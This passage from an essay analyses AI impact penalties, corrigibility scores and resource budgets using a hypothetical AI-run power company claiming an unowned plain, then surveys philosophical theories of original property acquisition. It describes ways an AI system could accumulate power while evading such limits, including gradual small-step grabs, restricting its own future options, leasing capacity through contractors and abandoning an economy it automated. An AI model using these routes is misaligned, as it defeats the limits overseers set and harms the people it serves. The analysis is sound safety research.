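A system could also take resources in steps so small that each one looks harmless. Turner addressed this in his 2018 proposal. For any auxiliary goal, the sizes of many small changes add up to at least the size of the overall change, so splitting a plan into finer steps can't reduce the total penalty. However, the 2019 formula sets no limit on that total. If the benefit of taking one unit of land outweighs the penalty, the same may well be true of the next unit.

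The 2018 proposal did limit impact. Turner defined one unit of impact as the penalty for running an imagined device that uses a little energy to make one paperclip. Designers would grant the agent a budget of N units. The formula scaled penalties so that exceeding the budget would subtract more than the highest utility the agent could earn. It also carried past penalties forward, so that the agent couldn't use the same allowance twice. A budget seems better suited to restraining gradual accumulation than a separate penalty for each step. It would still need renewing, and Turner's version reset the running total at long intervals, which he suggested should be 100 years.

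Stuart Armstrong, also an AI safety researcher, raised an objection that a budget doesn't resolve. Attainable utility depends on which choices the agent will have later, so an agent that can restrict its own later choices may be able to keep its measured attainable utility flat while its influence on the world grows. The objection applies to the own-goal version too. On the plain, the company's measured ability might barely change even though the town could no longer get the land.

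Turner basically agreed with Armstrong and had no fix. He replied that critics had often declared the method doomed, and that each problem had turned out to come from a design choice he could change. He said he would be surprised if this one could not be solved, but granted that it had remained after all his other improvements, which was some evidence that it was harder. His earlier fixes are only modest reassurance, because they all kept the assumption that Armstrong questioned.

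### Does the own-goal version give up too much?

Krakovna mainly objected that the own-goal version can't prevent side effects, even in principle. Random auxiliary goals cover many of the outcomes people might care about, but the assigned goal usually leaves most of them out. If the assigned goal included them, designers would have little need for a penalty. She also worried that readers would attribute the SafeLife results to the new version, when they came from an auxiliary goal unrelated to the task.

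Turner agreed that the own-goal version would do badly in SafeLife, but he had designed it for superintelligent systems. He suspected that such systems would affect the world mainly by seeking power. A sufficiently clever system would realize that breaking vases gets it into trouble, and would avoid doing so while people had power over it. He said he had started with power-seeking because researchers who can't deal with it alone can't deal with it and side effects together.

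Krakovna answered with the example of an AI system that designs viruses in a laboratory and accidentally lets one escape. The resulting pandemic might kill most people without helping the system earn more reward. The own-goal version would penalize the system for reading biology textbooks but not for causing the pandemic. Designers who relied on this version alone would therefore have no penalty for such accidents, though the example doesn't show that the penalty would fail to discourage the system from claiming the plain.

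Shah also questioned whether it makes sense to pursue a goal without becoming more able to pursue it. Turner compared this to the position of a factory manager whose boss wants a lot of paperclips this month but will fire anyone who increases production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours or find better steel. The power company would face similar questions every time it replaced an old panel. Turner later accepted that Shah and others had given good arguments that his equations didn't work as well as he would like. He still thought there might be a better way to express the idea.

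### Reward in trained networks

Turner has since added a warning to his essays on the penalty, which treat a reward function as if it specified an agent's goal. He now calls this a misconception that can seriously damage people's understanding of how AI works. In his view, reward during training mostly determines how strongly each experience changes the network and doesn't give the network a goal to pursue.

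The warning has little effect on the case for the gridworld planners. Their program calculated the adjusted reward for different plans and chose the highest, so the penalty influenced every decision. In the SafeLife agents, the penalty affected only how the network changed during training. A finished network doesn't have to calculate the penalty, because it acts on the habits it learned in training. If the training levels never included unclaimed land, the penalty could not have discouraged claiming it. A habit of leaving green cells alone might carry over to land, but this isn't guaranteed.

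The own-goal version is more exposed to this problem because it assumes that designers know the goal the system is pursuing. In his dissertation, Turner describes a possible future where designers reward agents for completing tasks, and the agents learn to value staying alive and gaining resources because these helped during training. The designers would then be penalizing increases in the agents' ability to achieve a goal they didn't have. The penalty might still discourage accumulation, since resources would usually help with the assigned task too. But this would depend on what the network learned, so the mathematical argument for the own-goal version would no longer be enough to show that the penalty works.

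### Recent uses of the idea

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied side effects in agents built on language models by testing what the agents do. A few recent works use parts of Turner's method.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* applies a similar penalty while the agent is running, using scores from overseers such as smaller models, and reports fewer ethical violations in simulated games. The penalty therefore doesn't rely on habits from training, but it would restrain a land claim only if the claim changed the overseers' scores. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each action with idling, as Turner and colleagues did, but penalizes only negative effects, so it drops the part of their penalty that applies to resource gains.

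Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, uses the idea in a theory of corrigible agents, meaning agents that let people correct them or switch them off. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate scores in strict order of priority. They cover deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having little impact and doing the task. The impact score is based on this formula:

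Impact = average over all i of |E[uᵢ before the action] − E[uᵢ after the action]|

Each uᵢ is an auxiliary measure of the state of the world, between 0 and 1, and E is its expected value given what the agent believes. Suppose the only such measure is the company's share of the area's 110 units. Claiming the plain raises that share from 0.09 to 0.91, so the impact is 0.82 whether or not a rival wants the land. The original penalty almost vanishes when no rival wants it, because that penalty compares what the agent could achieve later, whereas Nayebi's formula compares the world before and after the action. But his proofs don't require any particular auxiliary measure, so a designer would have to think to include this one.

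Nayebi proves that, in a single-round game, an agent with these priorities will wait for human approval, leave the off-switch working, tell the truth and minimize its measured impact. For longer games, he proves a limit on the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step.

The longer guarantee doesn't cover a system that gives distant rewards enough weight to build up resources over years. The theorem requires a safety margin larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of all the weights, and the margin can't exceed α₄, the weight on the impact score. Since three other weights are larger than α₄, the sum is more than 4α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, so γ must be below 1/9. At that level, a reward two steps away keeps little more than 1% of its value. Nayebi says that the impact measure works for chats of about 4,000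 tokens, or word fragments, and that agents working with tools for hours will need richer training data.

A different approach is to reward an AI system for increasing people's power instead of penalizing increases in its own. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes how such a system could still end up with more power than the person it serves. In the example, a robot opens boxes of switches, and each switch controls one aspect of the world. The person can't open the boxes and can operate only some of the switches. The robot hands over those switches and keeps the rest, because handing over switches the person can't use would delay opening the next box. If each box held ten switches and the person could operate four, the robot would gain control of six aspects of the world for every four the person gained. It would leave its own switches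 alone unless using them helped it reach another box. If greater power also brought a greater risk of destruction, the expected loss could eventually match the person's benefit from opening another box.

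## What does each rule cost on an ambitious beneficial task?

Most people would welcome an AI system that supplied cheap, clean electricity to 100 million people, but any company that did this would have to become large. Suppose each person uses one kilowatt on average, so the task needs 100 gigawatts of new supply. The power company has 1 gigawatt today and operates beside a desert that nobody owns. Suppose anyone who added 1,000 gigawatts there would hold decisive power over the region. These figures are illustrative, like those for the solar plain.

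Under a boundary constraint, the company's AI system can build across the desert, open markets in districts that never had a grid, and reinvest the profits. If its capacity grows by 50% a year, it finishes the task during the twelfth year. The constraint doesn't require it to stop then, and at the same growth rate it passes 1,000 gigawatts during the eighteenth year.

An attainable-utility penalty lowers the system's score for the same construction, because power stations that supply a hundred million people could also serve many other goals. Whether the system still builds them depends on the penalty's multiplier, λ.

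### Turning down the penalty

Turner's method is to start with a λ so high that the agent does nothing, lower it slowly, and stop when the agent does something useful. To see how this works, suppose the penalty is simply proportional to new capacity. That is generous to the penalty, since the published formulas can charge very little for a large claim that nobody contests. Utility runs from 0 to 1, and the agent picks the plan with the highest value of:

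Utility − λ × new gigawatts

| Plan | New gigawatts | Utility | The agent picks it when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | above 0.015 |
| Supply the cities | 40 | 0.6 | 0.005 to 0.015 |
| Supply all 100 million people | 100 | 0.9 | 0.00011 to 0.005 |
| Take the whole desert | 1,000 | 1.0 | below 0.00011 |

Taking the whole desert scores slightly higher than supplying everyone because the huge reserve makes blackouts almost impossible. Each threshold for λ is the extra utility divided by the extra capacity. For example, going from supplying the cities to supplying everyone adds 0.3 of utility for 60 gigawatts, so the agent makes that move once λ falls below 0.005. Turner proved that as designers relax the penalty, an agent first takes the options that add the most utility per unit of impact, so each further unit of utility requires more impact than the last.

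Real designers won't have such a table. Turner therefore looked for a guarantee that requires less information, and found one that depends on four numbers:

Guaranteed margin = (utility of best acceptable plan − utility of worst acceptable plan) × (impact of smallest catastrophe / impact of largest acceptable plan)

The margin is the factor by which λ can shrink between the point where the agent is sure to choose something at least acceptable and the point where it could choose a catastrophic plan. Once λ times the impact of the best acceptable plan is less than the utility gap between the best and worst acceptable plans, the best one beats every plan that isn't good enough. A catastrophic plan can't beat doing nothing while λ times its impact exceeds 1, because no plan has a utility above 1.

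In the example, the smallest catastrophe has ten times the impact of the largest acceptable plan, and acceptable plans range from 0.6 to 0.9 in utility, so the margin is 3. If the utility range and the 1,000-gigawatt threshold for decisive power stay the same, the margin depends on the size of the task as follows.

| People supplied | New gigawatts | Impact of smallest catastrophe, relative to the task | Guaranteed margin |
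|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 1,000 times | 300 |
| 10 million | 10 | 100 times | 30 |
| 100 million | 100 | 10 times | 3 |
| 300 million | 300 | 3.3 times | 1 |

The gap narrows because a bigger task needs more capacity, while the capacity needed for decisive power stays the same. At 300 million people, a λ low enough to guarantee a useful plan may also be low enough to permit a catastrophic one.

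An advocate of the penalty could reply that nobody dominates a region with solar panels alone. The system would also have to resist shutdown, taxation and rivals, and a good measure of power would count those abilities too. This would help, but the sole supplier of electricity to a hundred million people has a great deal of leverage even before it resists anyone.

Turner points out that a team with a proven margin could still start with λ too low, because the margin is only relative. He suggests first allowing the agent only as much impact as making one paperclip requires, then raising the allowance by that amount after each trial. Designers with a margin of 3 could go faster by doubling the allowance, since no doubling would skip the whole safe range. If a national grid has a trillion times the impact of a paperclip, reaching that allowance would take about forty doublings. But each trial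 must last long enough to show whether the agent is doing anything useful. In the first months of a ten-year construction project, designers might mistake preparation for idleness and lower λ again.

*Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* describes a different reason to relax a penalty. An AI system could start by helping in low-impact ways while it learned what people want, and the penalty would shrink as the system gathered evidence. The company's system might supply one town under a heavy penalty and the whole region later. But by then, protection against a land grab would depend mostly on how well the system had learned people's values.

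### Does the agent either do nothing or optimize?

An idle agent would meet the standard of *Safety first*, because it does no harm. But designers who want the electricity will keep lowering λ until they get some. Krakovna, crediting Shah, objected that the own-goal version would then probably be useless, because depending on λ, the agent would either do nothing or simply optimize its reward.

The solar plain shows how this can happen. Suppose the system can claim any part of the 90 free units in one step, under the same assumptions as before. Each unit claimed adds 99 to future reward and λ/89.1 to the penalty. Both are proportional to the number of units, so the system claims nothing if λ is above about 8,821 and all 90 units if λ is below that, and no value of λ makes it strictly prefer to claim 40.

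Shah reached a similar conclusion with algebra. He simplified Turner's formula by replacing the denominator with a constant, and assumed a predictable world that stays still while the agent idles. If the agent never chooses an action that leaves it with worse prospects than idling, the penalties over a whole plan have the same effect as changing the reward in each later situation s to:

R(s) − k × V(s)

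Here V(s) is the agent's attainable utility in s, and k is a constant that grows with λ. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid situations in proportion to how good they are for its goal, whether it would reach them by seizing a desert or by designing a better panel. Shah thought this resembled satisficing and quantilizing, two simpler methods that he preferred. A satisficing agent settles for a result that is good enough, and a quantilizing agent picks at random from the better part of a set of ordinary actions.

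He also argued that with Turner's denominator, the penalties for always acting optimally add up to infinity, so the agent must prefer idling forever. This overstates the problem, because his sum doesn't discount later penalties. If they are discounted as rewards are, the total is λ/(γ(1 − γ)), or about 101λ when γ is 0.99. With a small enough λ, the agent would still act rather than idle. But the total penalty is the same whether the best plan supplies a village or a hundred million people, provided that the agent can always do better than idling.

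The either-or result depends on the reward rising steadily with capacity. In the example of the hundred million people, λ has useful middle values because the later gigawatts add less utility than the early ones. If the reward stops rising once everyone has reliable electricity, the system has no reason to take more, whatever λ is. The shape of the goal then provides much of the restraint that the designers wanted from the penalty.

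A related proposal, discussed in Forethought's newsletter, is to make AI systems averse to risk by giving them diminishing marginal utility. The discussion is about rebellion, and the proposal relies on a condition that would fail for AI systems powerful enough to rebel with near-certain success. Claiming an empty desert may carry little risk even for a much weaker system, so risk aversion would do less to prevent that than to prevent rebellion.

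### Plans that pay off late

Building a power line brings no reward until the line is finished. One questioner raised this problem with Turner, using the example of an AI system that is rewarded for making paperclips but must first move its arm towards some wire. The movement brings no immediate reward but improves the system's chances of getting reward later, so the own-goal version of the rule penalizes it.

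Turner replied that agents add up reward over time, so they can accept a step that brings no reward by itself. But he agreed that the penalty might be heavy, and he found it weird that his formula penalizes an agent for moving towards its objective.

For example, suppose the company's system can either earn a reward of 1 at every step by patching old lines or spend nine steps building a new line that yields 15 at the tenth. Ignoring discounting, the new line earns 5 more over the ten steps. But each of the nine preparatory steps incurs a penalty of about λ, while patching incurs none because it leaves the system's prospects unchanged. If λ is above about 0.56, the system patches old lines forever, even if the new line would give it no power over anyone.

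Another critic worried that the formula could encourage an agent to concentrate its gains in a few steps, because the penalty for a given gain is smaller when an even better opportunity is available at the same step. The agent might sacrifice some of its long-run prospects to do this, for instance by giving up distant galaxies to gain complete control of this one. Turner answered that capping the reward might prevent the problem, and that designers could look for such incentives in experiments.

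Turner later thought that penalizing an agent's average gain across several goals gives it more sensible incentives than penalizing gains in its own goal. He illustrated his original intention with a walker who starts 1,050 feet above sea level and may go anywhere between 1,000 and 1,400 feet. Similarly, an agent should be free to use roughly the resources it has, but be penalized heavily for gaining more. He was pessimistic about finding a simple formula for this. Even a perfect formula would be a problem for the power project, because a company with 1 gigawatt can't supply a hundred million people without gaining resources.

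### Harmless crossings and welcome ones

The boundary constraint has seemed to restrict the project very little so far because the desert is empty and the customers are willing. But the project also affects people who never agreed to it. A reader of *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* asked how much of a toxin one person can feed another before it becomes a violation, and whether the carbon dioxide in exhaled breath is acceptable. If every crossing counts as a violation, nobody may breathe near anyone else, and the company may not drive a truck past a house.

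Dalrymple's test of normal operating conditions would permit breathing and most traffic. Construction dust and noise are harder to judge because someone has to set a limit, and fifty building sites can each stay below it while their combined output exceeds it. Accident risk also adds up across sites. If a project has 10,000 sites, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring a bystander, at least one injury is almost certain. A rule that allows a 1% risk per site would permit this project, but applying the same limit to the project as a whole would forbid it.

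Some serious boundary crossings are welcome. Dalrymple gives the example of a surgeon who cuts into a consenting patient to remove a tumour. A system that protected boundaries too zealously would prevent the operation. To avoid this, a system needs what Dalrymple and Critch call "boundary protocols", which would let people agree to such crossings. Dalrymple said that Critch's full vision of these protocols, if it worked, would be strictly better than his own version of boundaries, but that he didn't see how to fill in the mathematics.

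Even with a working consent procedure, a large project can be difficult to complete. If a transmission line has to cross 10,000 properties, and each owner has a 1 in 1,000 chance of refusing, at least one refusal is almost certain. The company can reroute the line or offer more money, but an owner who knows that the route depends on their field can ask for a very high price. These refusals are a real drawback of requiring consent, although they also give people some say over a system that is becoming more powerful.

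Consent doesn't settle every case either. Suppose a broken line on private land is about to start a fire that would destroy several homes, and the owner is away. A strict constraint forbids the system to enter. In a discussion under *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, the compiler wondered whether hard cases would require minimizing net boundary violations. The system could then cross one fence to save the homes. But the compiler disliked how close this comes to utilitarianism, which judges acts by their overall results. Minimizing net violations would also replace a firm prohibition with a calculation that a clever system could get wrong.

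### Limiting the task

Designers could instead limit the task, so the system has less reason to expand. In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, Dalrymple proposes keeping very powerful AI in a box and extracting only safe plans that solve bounded tasks over finite time horizons. Supplying 100 gigawatts for twenty years would fit these limits, but generating as much electricity as possible would not.

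*The Open Agency Model* makes a similar contrast. It warns that agents with open-ended goals may have a motive to secretly plan to gain power, and proposes organizing AI systems into "agencies" that carry out tasks with limits on time and budget. A commenter on its LessWrong copy replied that designers could give a single agent the same limits. If so, the company could limit its existing system without adopting a new architecture.

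A system with a deadline has no reason to make investments that pay off only after the task ends, but the deadline does much less to limit growth before then. At 50% a year, capacity grows about 8-fold in five years, 58-fold in ten and 438-fold in fifteen. Splitting the project into five-year tasks would let people decide every five years whether the system should continue with everything it had built. But the system might then neglect a line that takes seven years to build, unless someone makes that line a separate task.

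Limiting how much electricity the system supplies doesn't remove its reason to take more land either. If the task is to keep a hundred million people supplied, each additional reserve of panels makes failure less likely, though by a smaller amount each time. A system that maximizes its chance of success could fill the desert with panels without selling one extra kilowatt-hour. A resource budget directly limits how much the system may hold, for example to 100 gigawatts of capacity and the land it requires.

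In the earlier example, a budget provides a tighter limit than a penalty and loses less of the benefit. With a budget of 100 new gigawatts, the system chooses the best plan within the limit and supplies everyone. A penalty with λ at 0.01 gives the same ceiling, because no plan can add more than 1 to utility and the penalty on 100 gigawatts is already 1. But at that λ the system supplies only the cities, leaving 60 million people without electricity. Designers have to lower λ below 0.005 before the system will supply everyone, which raises the guaranteed ceiling above 200 gigawatts.

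This advantage depends on knowing roughly how much the task needs. If designers set the budget at 300 gigawatts to be safe, the system will use all of it whenever the extra capacity makes blackouts even slightly less likely. A penalty discourages such marginal uses. Turner also showed that if raising an impact limit to some level never makes a catastrophic plan the best choice, then a penalty with the matching exchange rate won't make one the best choice either. Designers could set a budget as a ceiling and apply a small penalty below it.

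A budget should also cover what the system controls as well as what it owns. Otherwise, the system could stay below 100 gigawatts while a contractor builds another 500 and leases them to it. A budget large enough for this task would still leave one company supplying a hundred million people, who could become dependent on it even if it never claimed another hectare.

A designer could help with this by requiring the system to return the surplus when the task ends, including its power stations and any profit above an agreed amount. The system would also have to pass on the skills to run the stations, because owning them would be little help to people who couldn't run them. A commenter on the compilation imagined an AI system that automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it, and then stops maintaining it.

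Customer ownership of each station from the day it opens would be safer still. If boundaries include property, the stations would then lie inside the customers' boundaries, and a boundary constraint would forbid the system from taking them back. The original penalty would be small for auxiliary goals that require control of the stations, because the system would never gain that control. The own-goal version would still penalize the construction if the assigned goal is to supply people, since new stations serve that goal whoever owns them.

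The table below shows how the rules apply to six things the company's system might do, assuming that boundaries include property and that customers and recipients consent.

| What the system does | Boundary constraint | Original penalty | Own-goal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work, such as running its existing panels | Permits it | No charge | No charge |
| Claims unowned land | Permits any amount | Small charge if the land would stay free, large if a rival is about to take it | Charge, which may be no larger for a huge claim than for a small one |
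| Steals panels | Forbids it | Same charge as for claiming equally useful free panels | Same charge as for claiming equally useful free panels |
| Sabotages panels | Forbids it | Charge only if the damage affects an auxiliary goal | No charge unless the damage helps its own goal |
| Wins a new market | Permits it | Charge if the income or customers help with auxiliary goals, larger if a rival is close behind | Charge if the market improves its future prospects, however much customers benefit |
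| Builds capacity and then hands it over | Permits it | Charge for gaining control and another for giving it up, but little if the recipients own it from the start | Charge for building, none for handing over |

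## When does taking what nobody owns wrong other people?

In philosophy, the problem of original acquisition is how anyone can come to own something that had no owner before. Many philosophers who work on it begin from self-ownership, the libertarian principle that works much like a boundary constraint. Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka accept this principle, but point out in *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant* that it settles very little about who may own the rest of the world, beyond stopping a taker from claiming the space that other people can't help occupying.

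Claiming the plain still changes what the residents may do. Today they may walk across it, graze sheep on it or put up panels there. Once the company owns it, they will need permission, and the police will back a refusal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership*, private property needs a public justification partly because the public pays for the force that upholds it.

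### Enough, and as good

John Locke gave the classic answer in his *Second Treatise* (1689). He believed that God gave the earth to everyone in common, but that people would starve if they needed everyone's consent before eating. He argued that people own their labour, so someone who gathers acorns mixes their labour with them and comes to own them. He added a condition, now called the Lockean proviso, that there must be "enough, and as good left in common for others". A man who drinks from a river injures nobody, in Locke's view, because the others still have a whole river of the same water.

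Locke also held that people may take only what they can use before it spoils. If the grass in a fenced field rots, anyone else may take the field. He expected these limits to keep holdings small, since one man could never work all the land and could consume only a little of its produce. Money then allowed larger holdings, because gold doesn't spoil and people had agreed to value it. Locke's limits would hardly restrain the power company, because its machines can build on all 90 units and a system that maximizes electricity has a use for every one.

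The idea of mixing labour is the weaker part of the theory. Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or just wastes the juice. He added that building a fence around a territory would presumably make the builder the owner of only the fence and the ground under it. The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, thought the labour hardly matters. If someone drinks from a stream, the fact that nobody is worse off is a much better defence than the effort of swallowing.

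So most of the argument concerns the proviso. Locke wrote that a person who leaves as much as others can use "does as good as take nothing at all". By this reasoning, the company may take 60 units of the plain if the residents could never use more than 30. But if people could eventually use all of it, the proviso, read strictly, seems to forbid any claim.

Suppose 91 households each want one unit of the plain, which has only 90 units. The 90th household to make a claim leaves the last one with nothing, so its claim breaks the proviso. But if the 90th claim is forbidden, the 89th claim leaves the 90th household with nothing it can rightfully take, so that claim breaks the proviso too. The same reasoning rules out the 88th claim, and so on back to the first.

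Counting future generations makes the problem worse, because someone will always arrive after the land has run out. David Schmidtz (2002), in *The Institution of Property*, quotes several philosophers who concluded that no one could ever satisfy the proviso. One of them, Jeremy Waldron, observed that if the proviso were a necessary condition, people facing scarcity could legitimately do nothing but starve.

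### Nozick's weaker proviso

Nozick avoided this conclusion by distinguishing two kinds of loss. When the company claims the plain, residents lose the chance to claim part of it themselves, and they lose any free use they were making of it, such as grazing. The strict proviso counts both losses unless something makes up for them, but Nozick's weaker version counts only the lost use. The 91st household then has no complaint about the 90th claim if it can still use other unclaimed land as before, so the first step of the argument fails.

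Under Nozick's version, a claim doesn't create permanent ownership if losing the use of the thing leaves other people worse off than they would be had it stayed in common use. Like the inaction baseline, this test compares the result with what would otherwise have happened, but it measures other people's situation rather than the agent's abilities. A taker who would make others worse off may still take the thing by compensating them.

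Suppose the residents' grazing is worth $5,000 a year. The company claims the plain, ends the grazing and sells the town cheap electricity that saves it $6,000 a year. The company has satisfied the proviso, however much it earns from the land. The town's lost room to grow doesn't count, because that was only a chance to claim land later.

Nozick's treatment of discoveries complicates this answer. He imagines someone who finds a medicinal substance in a remote place and takes the whole supply. Nobody is worse off at first, since no one else would have found it. Over the years, it becomes more likely that someone else would have, so Nozick suggests that the finder's rights might have a limit, such as a restriction on leaving the substance to heirs. By the same reasoning, if the town would have reached the plain in twenty years, the company's title might need to weaken at that point. This reasoning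 is hard to reconcile with Nozick's refusal to count a lost chance to appropriate as a harm.

The proviso is more restrictive for someone who controls a necessity. A person may not claim the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. The same limit applies if he owned one of many waterholes and the others dried up through no fault of his, although Nozick thought the case would be different if his survived because he had taken special precautions. The proviso also applies to later purchases, so a person who may not claim all the drinkable water in the world may not claim some of it and buy the rest either.

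In principle, this rule applies to gradual accumulation. Nozick doubted that it would matter in practice, because the price of the remaining supply rises as a buyer acquires more. He imagined an exception in which someone made secret bids to all the owners at once, and each sold believing that the others still had plenty. An AI system that can negotiate with thousands of owners simultaneously could do this more easily than a person could. Rising prices also don't slow claims on things that nobody owns.

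However, Nozick thought life without any private property would be so poor that the proviso would be violated only in a catastrophe or a situation like a desert island. He accepted even control of a necessity if it didn't come from depriving anyone. For example, a researcher who makes a life-saving drug out of common chemicals may sell it only on his own terms, because others can get the same chemicals. If the company became the region's only supplier by inventing better panels made from ordinary sand, Nozick's proviso would not protect the town.

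Winning a new market is even easier to defend. Nozick does not count the harm that a seller suffers from competition. Schmidtz (2018), in *Property*, illustrates the principle with an English judge's reasoning from 1707. Luring pupils away from a school by opening a better one is no legal wrong, because the pupils never belonged to the first school, but frightening them away with gunfire is. On this view, the company may take every customer in the region as long as it wins them with a better offer.

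### Compared with what?

Cohen objected that common use is only one of the things that might have happened to the land. Suppose a fully developed plain would earn $90,000 a year. The company and the town could divide the benefit in many ways, but four are enough to show the problem.

| What happens to the plain | Company's yearly gain | Town's yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| It stays in common use | $0 | $5,000 |
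| The company claims it and sells the town cheap power | $84,000 | $6,000 |
| The town claims it and pays the company to build | $6,000 | $84,000 |
| They claim it together and share equally | $45,000 | $45,000 |

Nozick's proviso compares the company's claim only with common use, so an extra $1,000 for the town is enough to justify the claim. The residents could reasonably ask why they shouldn't compare it with the third or fourth arrangement, since the only thing that favours the company is that it got there first.

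Cohen also noticed that Nozick's proviso allows all land to become private property, even if some people are left with none, as long as those people are compensated for losing access. A rule that simply protected people's free use of land would forbid this. Michael Otsuka (2006), in *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian*, follows Cohen and objects that a "first grabber" could monopolize every chance to improve one's life through acquisition, as long as everyone else lives no worse than hunters and gatherers without private land.

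Schmidtz would reply that appropriation creates most of the wealth that people later argue about, so this picture of grabbing is misleading. Few people today would trade places with the settlers who founded Jamestown, Virginia, in 1607, though critics talk as if the first settlers got the good things for free and left the scraps. Latecomers can't claim virgin land, but they can buy far more than the settlers could, and the poorest of them can expect to live decades longer. Locke had made a similar point, estimating that a cultivated acre yields at least ten times as much as a wild one, so a farmer who lives off ten acres instead of a hundred in effect gives ninety to mankind.

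Schmidtz adds that leaving things in common often fails to preserve them. On some coral reefs in the Philippines and Tonga, people catch fish by pouring bleach into the water, which also kills the coral. If one fisherman refrains, others can still use bleach, so someone has to gain the right to keep others out if the reef is to be protected. Schmidtz concludes that when a resource is scarce, Locke's proviso requires people to take it out of the commons.

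This is a good answer to the claim that every taking leaves less for others, but it gives the company less support. Unlike using a reef, using sunlight today doesn't reduce tomorrow's supply, and the empty plain won't be ruined if it stays unclaimed for now. Schmidtz's case also works as well for group ownership. He says it is secondary whether individuals or a group restrict access to a reef, and he doesn't try to settle which mix of private and public property is best. The town could develop the plain and produce the same wealth.

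Schmidtz could still defend the rule that gives ownership to the first claimant. He compares property to a game in which a move needs no justification of its own if the game as a whole benefits people. A clear rule of first possession encourages discovery and prevents disputes. But we can't infer from Jamestown whether the rule would still benefit people if one claimant could act much faster than the rest. Latecomers there did well because others wanted their labour and goods, and a self-sufficient AI-run company might want neither.

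### Equal shares and equal opportunity

Left-libertarians accept self-ownership but hold that natural resources belong to everyone in some egalitarian way. In one version, everyone jointly owns the plain, so any claim to it needs collective approval and the residents could veto the company's project. Locke's worry that people would starve while waiting for consent applies to this version, especially if approval has to be unanimous.

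Hillel Steiner's *Capitalism, justice and equal starts* (1987) argues instead that each person is entitled to an equal share of the value of natural resources, perhaps paid as a lump sum when they come of age. A taker doesn't need anyone's permission but has to pay for taking more than an equal share, at the price the rights would fetch in a competitive market.

Suppose the undeveloped plain would rent for $20,000 a year and 1,000 people have equal claims to it, including the company's 100 owners. The company claims the whole plain and pays the $20,000 into a fund. Its owners get $2,000 back, and the other 900 people share $18,000. If the owners had taken only a tenth of the plain and others had claimed the rest, the owners would get back as much as they paid.

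The town's share of the rent depends heavily on who belongs to the group. *Left-Libertarianism and Global Justice* proposes a worldwide fund into which countries pay for the natural resources they have taken. If the plain's rent went to about eight billion people, the town would receive almost nothing from it, though it would also have a share in every other plain. The rent also depends on demand, so if nobody else wants the land this year, the company pays almost nothing, much as the original attainable-utility penalty nearly vanishes for an uncontested claim.

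The payment covers only the value of the raw land, so the company keeps the value its power stations add. Locke guessed that labour accounts for between 90% and 99% of the value of useful things. If he was right, paying everyone an equal share of the value of natural resources would barely slow a successful company. But his figures come from an economy in which labour was scarce. If machines made labour cheap, land and energy might account for much more of the value, and the payment would be larger. Cohen observes that inequality is harder to defend the less labour contributes to the value of things, so the company's moral claim to its profits would also be weaker.

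Otsuka's condition is more demanding. People may take unowned resources only if they leave enough for everyone else to acquire an "equally advantageous share", one that lets each person reach the same level of well-being. If two people divide the plain and one has a disability and needs twice as much electricity to live equally well, that person should get 60 units and the other 30. The company could not claim all 90 units unless the town had something else equally advantageous.

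Equal opportunity doesn't guarantee equal results. In Otsuka's example, Adrian and Bruce begin with equal shares and equal talents. Adrian works and invests while Bruce lies on the beach, and Otsuka thinks it would be unfair to even out their wealth afterwards. But he rules out inheritance, so that each generation can start afresh. That ban wouldn't break up a company's holdings, because a company doesn't die. If a company grew from a fair share to 90% of everything by reinvesting, people would have little ground to object under Otsuka's principle until newcomers could no longer acquire an equal share.

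Otsuka also wants self-ownership to be "robust", meaning that people have enough resources that necessity never forces them to work for others. He pictures an island where people who can't work own the beaches, and the others, who farm, trade food for access. He acknowledges that the arrangement fails if the farmers want nothing beyond their own subsistence. The town would have the same difficulty with a company that wanted nothing the town could offer.

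Right-libertarians have two main complaints about such schemes. A contributor to Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory* (2012) argues that an equal right to the earth either conflicts with self-ownership or runs into severe problems in defining an equal share. The contributor also thinks it isn't irresponsible to start without believing in a natural right to the earth, which would put the burden of proof on egalitarians. The Mises Review objects that Otsuka's version makes self-ownership almost worthless for healthy and talented people, who get fewer resources because of their advantages. These objections are serious for a complete theory of justice but matter less for the plain, where any plausible measure of equality would count a split of 90 units to nothing as unequal.

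### Enough for a decent life

Some philosophers, including Fabian Wendt, think that property holders must leave others enough, but not necessarily an equal share. Under this sufficiency proviso, the company may claim the whole plain if every resident can still get the power, water and income needed for a decent life. Dalrymple has a similar aim in proposing a list of basics that includes clean air and clean water. The sufficiency minimum is much higher than Nozick's, which is only what people would have had without private property.

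An early version came from the French socialist Charles Fourier, who thought that civilization owed everyone a guaranteed minimum because it had taken away their freedom to gather, pasture and hunt. Nozick replied that civilization would owe something only to the people it had left worse off overall. They disagree about whether the minimum compensates people for a loss or meets a need they have regardless of what they would otherwise have had.

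*A Minimalist Theory of Appropriation* (2022) argues instead that any natural right people have to take unowned resources comes from a deeper right to preserve themselves, and so covers only a strictly limited amount. The company's owners don't need 90 units of solar capacity to survive, so they would have no natural right to the plain. A government might still grant them a legal right to it.

### Power without interference

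The philosopher Philip Pettit would begin with the relationship between the company and the town. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are unfree whenever someone else has an unchecked power to interfere in their choices, even if that person never uses it. He calls this domination. A kind master may go years without beating his slave or giving him an order, but the slave still depends on the master's goodwill and has reason to keep him happy.

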